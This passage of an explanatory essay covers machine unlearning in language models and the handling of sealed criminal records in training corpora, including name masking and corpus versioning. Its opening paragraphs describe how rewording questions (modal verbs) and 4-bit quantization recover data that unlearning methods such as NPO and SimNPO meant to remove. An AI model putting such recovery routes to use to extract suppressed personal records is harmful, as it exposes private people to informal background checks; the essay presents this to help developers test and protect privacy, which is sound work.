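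Rewording a question can also get around unlearning. *TULIP* (2026) reports that NPO and a related method, SimNPO, did much worse when the researchers rephrased the questions. The paper's own method, which changes the model at the point where the answer becomes readable in its internal activity, held up well against rewording. It also held up when the researchers stored each of the model's parameters in 8 bits, but it weakened at 4 bits. People often compress downloaded models this way to run them on cheaper computers, so they could partly undo the unlearning by accident.

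*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared ways of rewording English questions after unlearning with SimNPO. Questions with modal verbs, such as "can" or "might", gave the best access to the correct answer in all three model families. Those questions had also worked best before unlearning, so SimNPO had mostly failed to close an existing gap. A developer who tests only one wording of a question will overestimate how much the model has forgotten.

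A survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), concludes that current tests cannot guarantee that forgotten data is unrecoverable. Unlearning is still worth using until the next full training run, but a developer shouldn't tell Pruitt that the model has erased his record. Removing text before training is more dependable, as the *Deep Ignorance* experiments suggested for text about biological threats.

### A sealed conviction still happened

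Sealing a record limits who may see it, but the events it describes still happened. The Supreme Court's decisions in *Cox* and *Florida Star* make it hard for a state to punish someone for accurately reporting what a court had made public, and some state courts have applied similar reasoning to cleared records. In *G.D. v. Kenny* (2011), for example, the New Jersey Supreme Court held that people who mentioned a man's expunged drug conviction in campaign flyers could still defend themselves by showing that what they said was true.

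Some publishers keep records online after a court seals them. Techdirt's *Should A Court Allow A Case To Disappear Entirely* describes a person who said that search results about an old lawsuit were making it hard to find a job. The site had posted the court documents and refused to take them down even after learning that the court had sealed the case. *Takedown & legal process* sets out the policy of a website that copies federal press releases. If a court later dismisses, seals or expunges a person's case, the website keeps the release but adds a note about the outcome and lets the person reply.

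The objection is strong for newspapers and archives, which would become unreliable if they rewrote old stories whenever the law changed. It also matters for reporting on people in power, because a voter may reasonably want to know about a candidate's conviction even if a state has sealed it.

The case for keeping names from sealed records is weaker when a chatbot is asked about a private person. An employer who asks a chatbot about an applicant is running an informal background check, which clean slate laws are meant to stop. Masking Pruitt's name would still let a researcher use his case to study whether one police unit arrests too many people for possession. So a developer can reasonably mask the names of private people in sealed cases, keep the rest of the text, and leave convictions of public officials unchanged. A note like the website's would work less well in a corpus, because a model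 can learn the accusation without learning the note.

### Keeping a corpus up to date

A developer has to find a record to remove it, so each document needs a source identifier, such as the court, docket number and document number. The Pile of Law stores each document's web address and download date, which is a good start. Its creation dates are less dependable because, for court opinions, they show when someone uploaded the text to CourtListener, not when the judge issued the opinion.

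Corpora also need dated versions, and developers need to record which version each model trained on. Otherwise they can't tell which models trained on a document before a court withdrew it. For example, Hugging Face's *Common Pile v0.1 Raw Data* lists the Common Pile's court cases as last updated on 6 June 2025. Any case that a court has sealed since then could still be there. Willison (2025) notes in *common-pile/caselaw_access_project* that the Comma models were trained partly on this collection. If the maintainers withdrew a case now, developers could tell from the version date that the existing models had probably trained on it.

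Scheduled checks would catch most changes to court opinions. Free Law Project's *Bulk Legal Data* describes files that the group regenerates at the end of each quarter. Each file is a complete copy, not a list of changes, so a developer has to compare it with the previous one:

1. List the identifiers that have disappeared, and find out whether a court ordered the removal or CourtListener only merged two duplicates.
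2. Compare the text of the remaining documents, because a redacted opinion may keep its identifier.
3. Update the corpus, and publish the identifiers of changed documents so that people with copies can do the same. The list should not include names, or it would become a register of people with sealed cases.

Federal filings have to be checked one by one, but a corpus contains far fewer of them than PACER does. A program making one lookup per second could check the Pile of Law's two million filings in about 23 days.

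None of this would find the local news story about Pruitt, which has no docket number and which nobody has to withdraw. For web pages, a developer could instead use the waiting periods in the clean slate laws to decide what to mask before training. Missouri will seal some convictions after one year and others after three, and a model can easily stay in use that long. The developer could therefore mask a private person's name next to a minor drug conviction without waiting for the state to seal the record.
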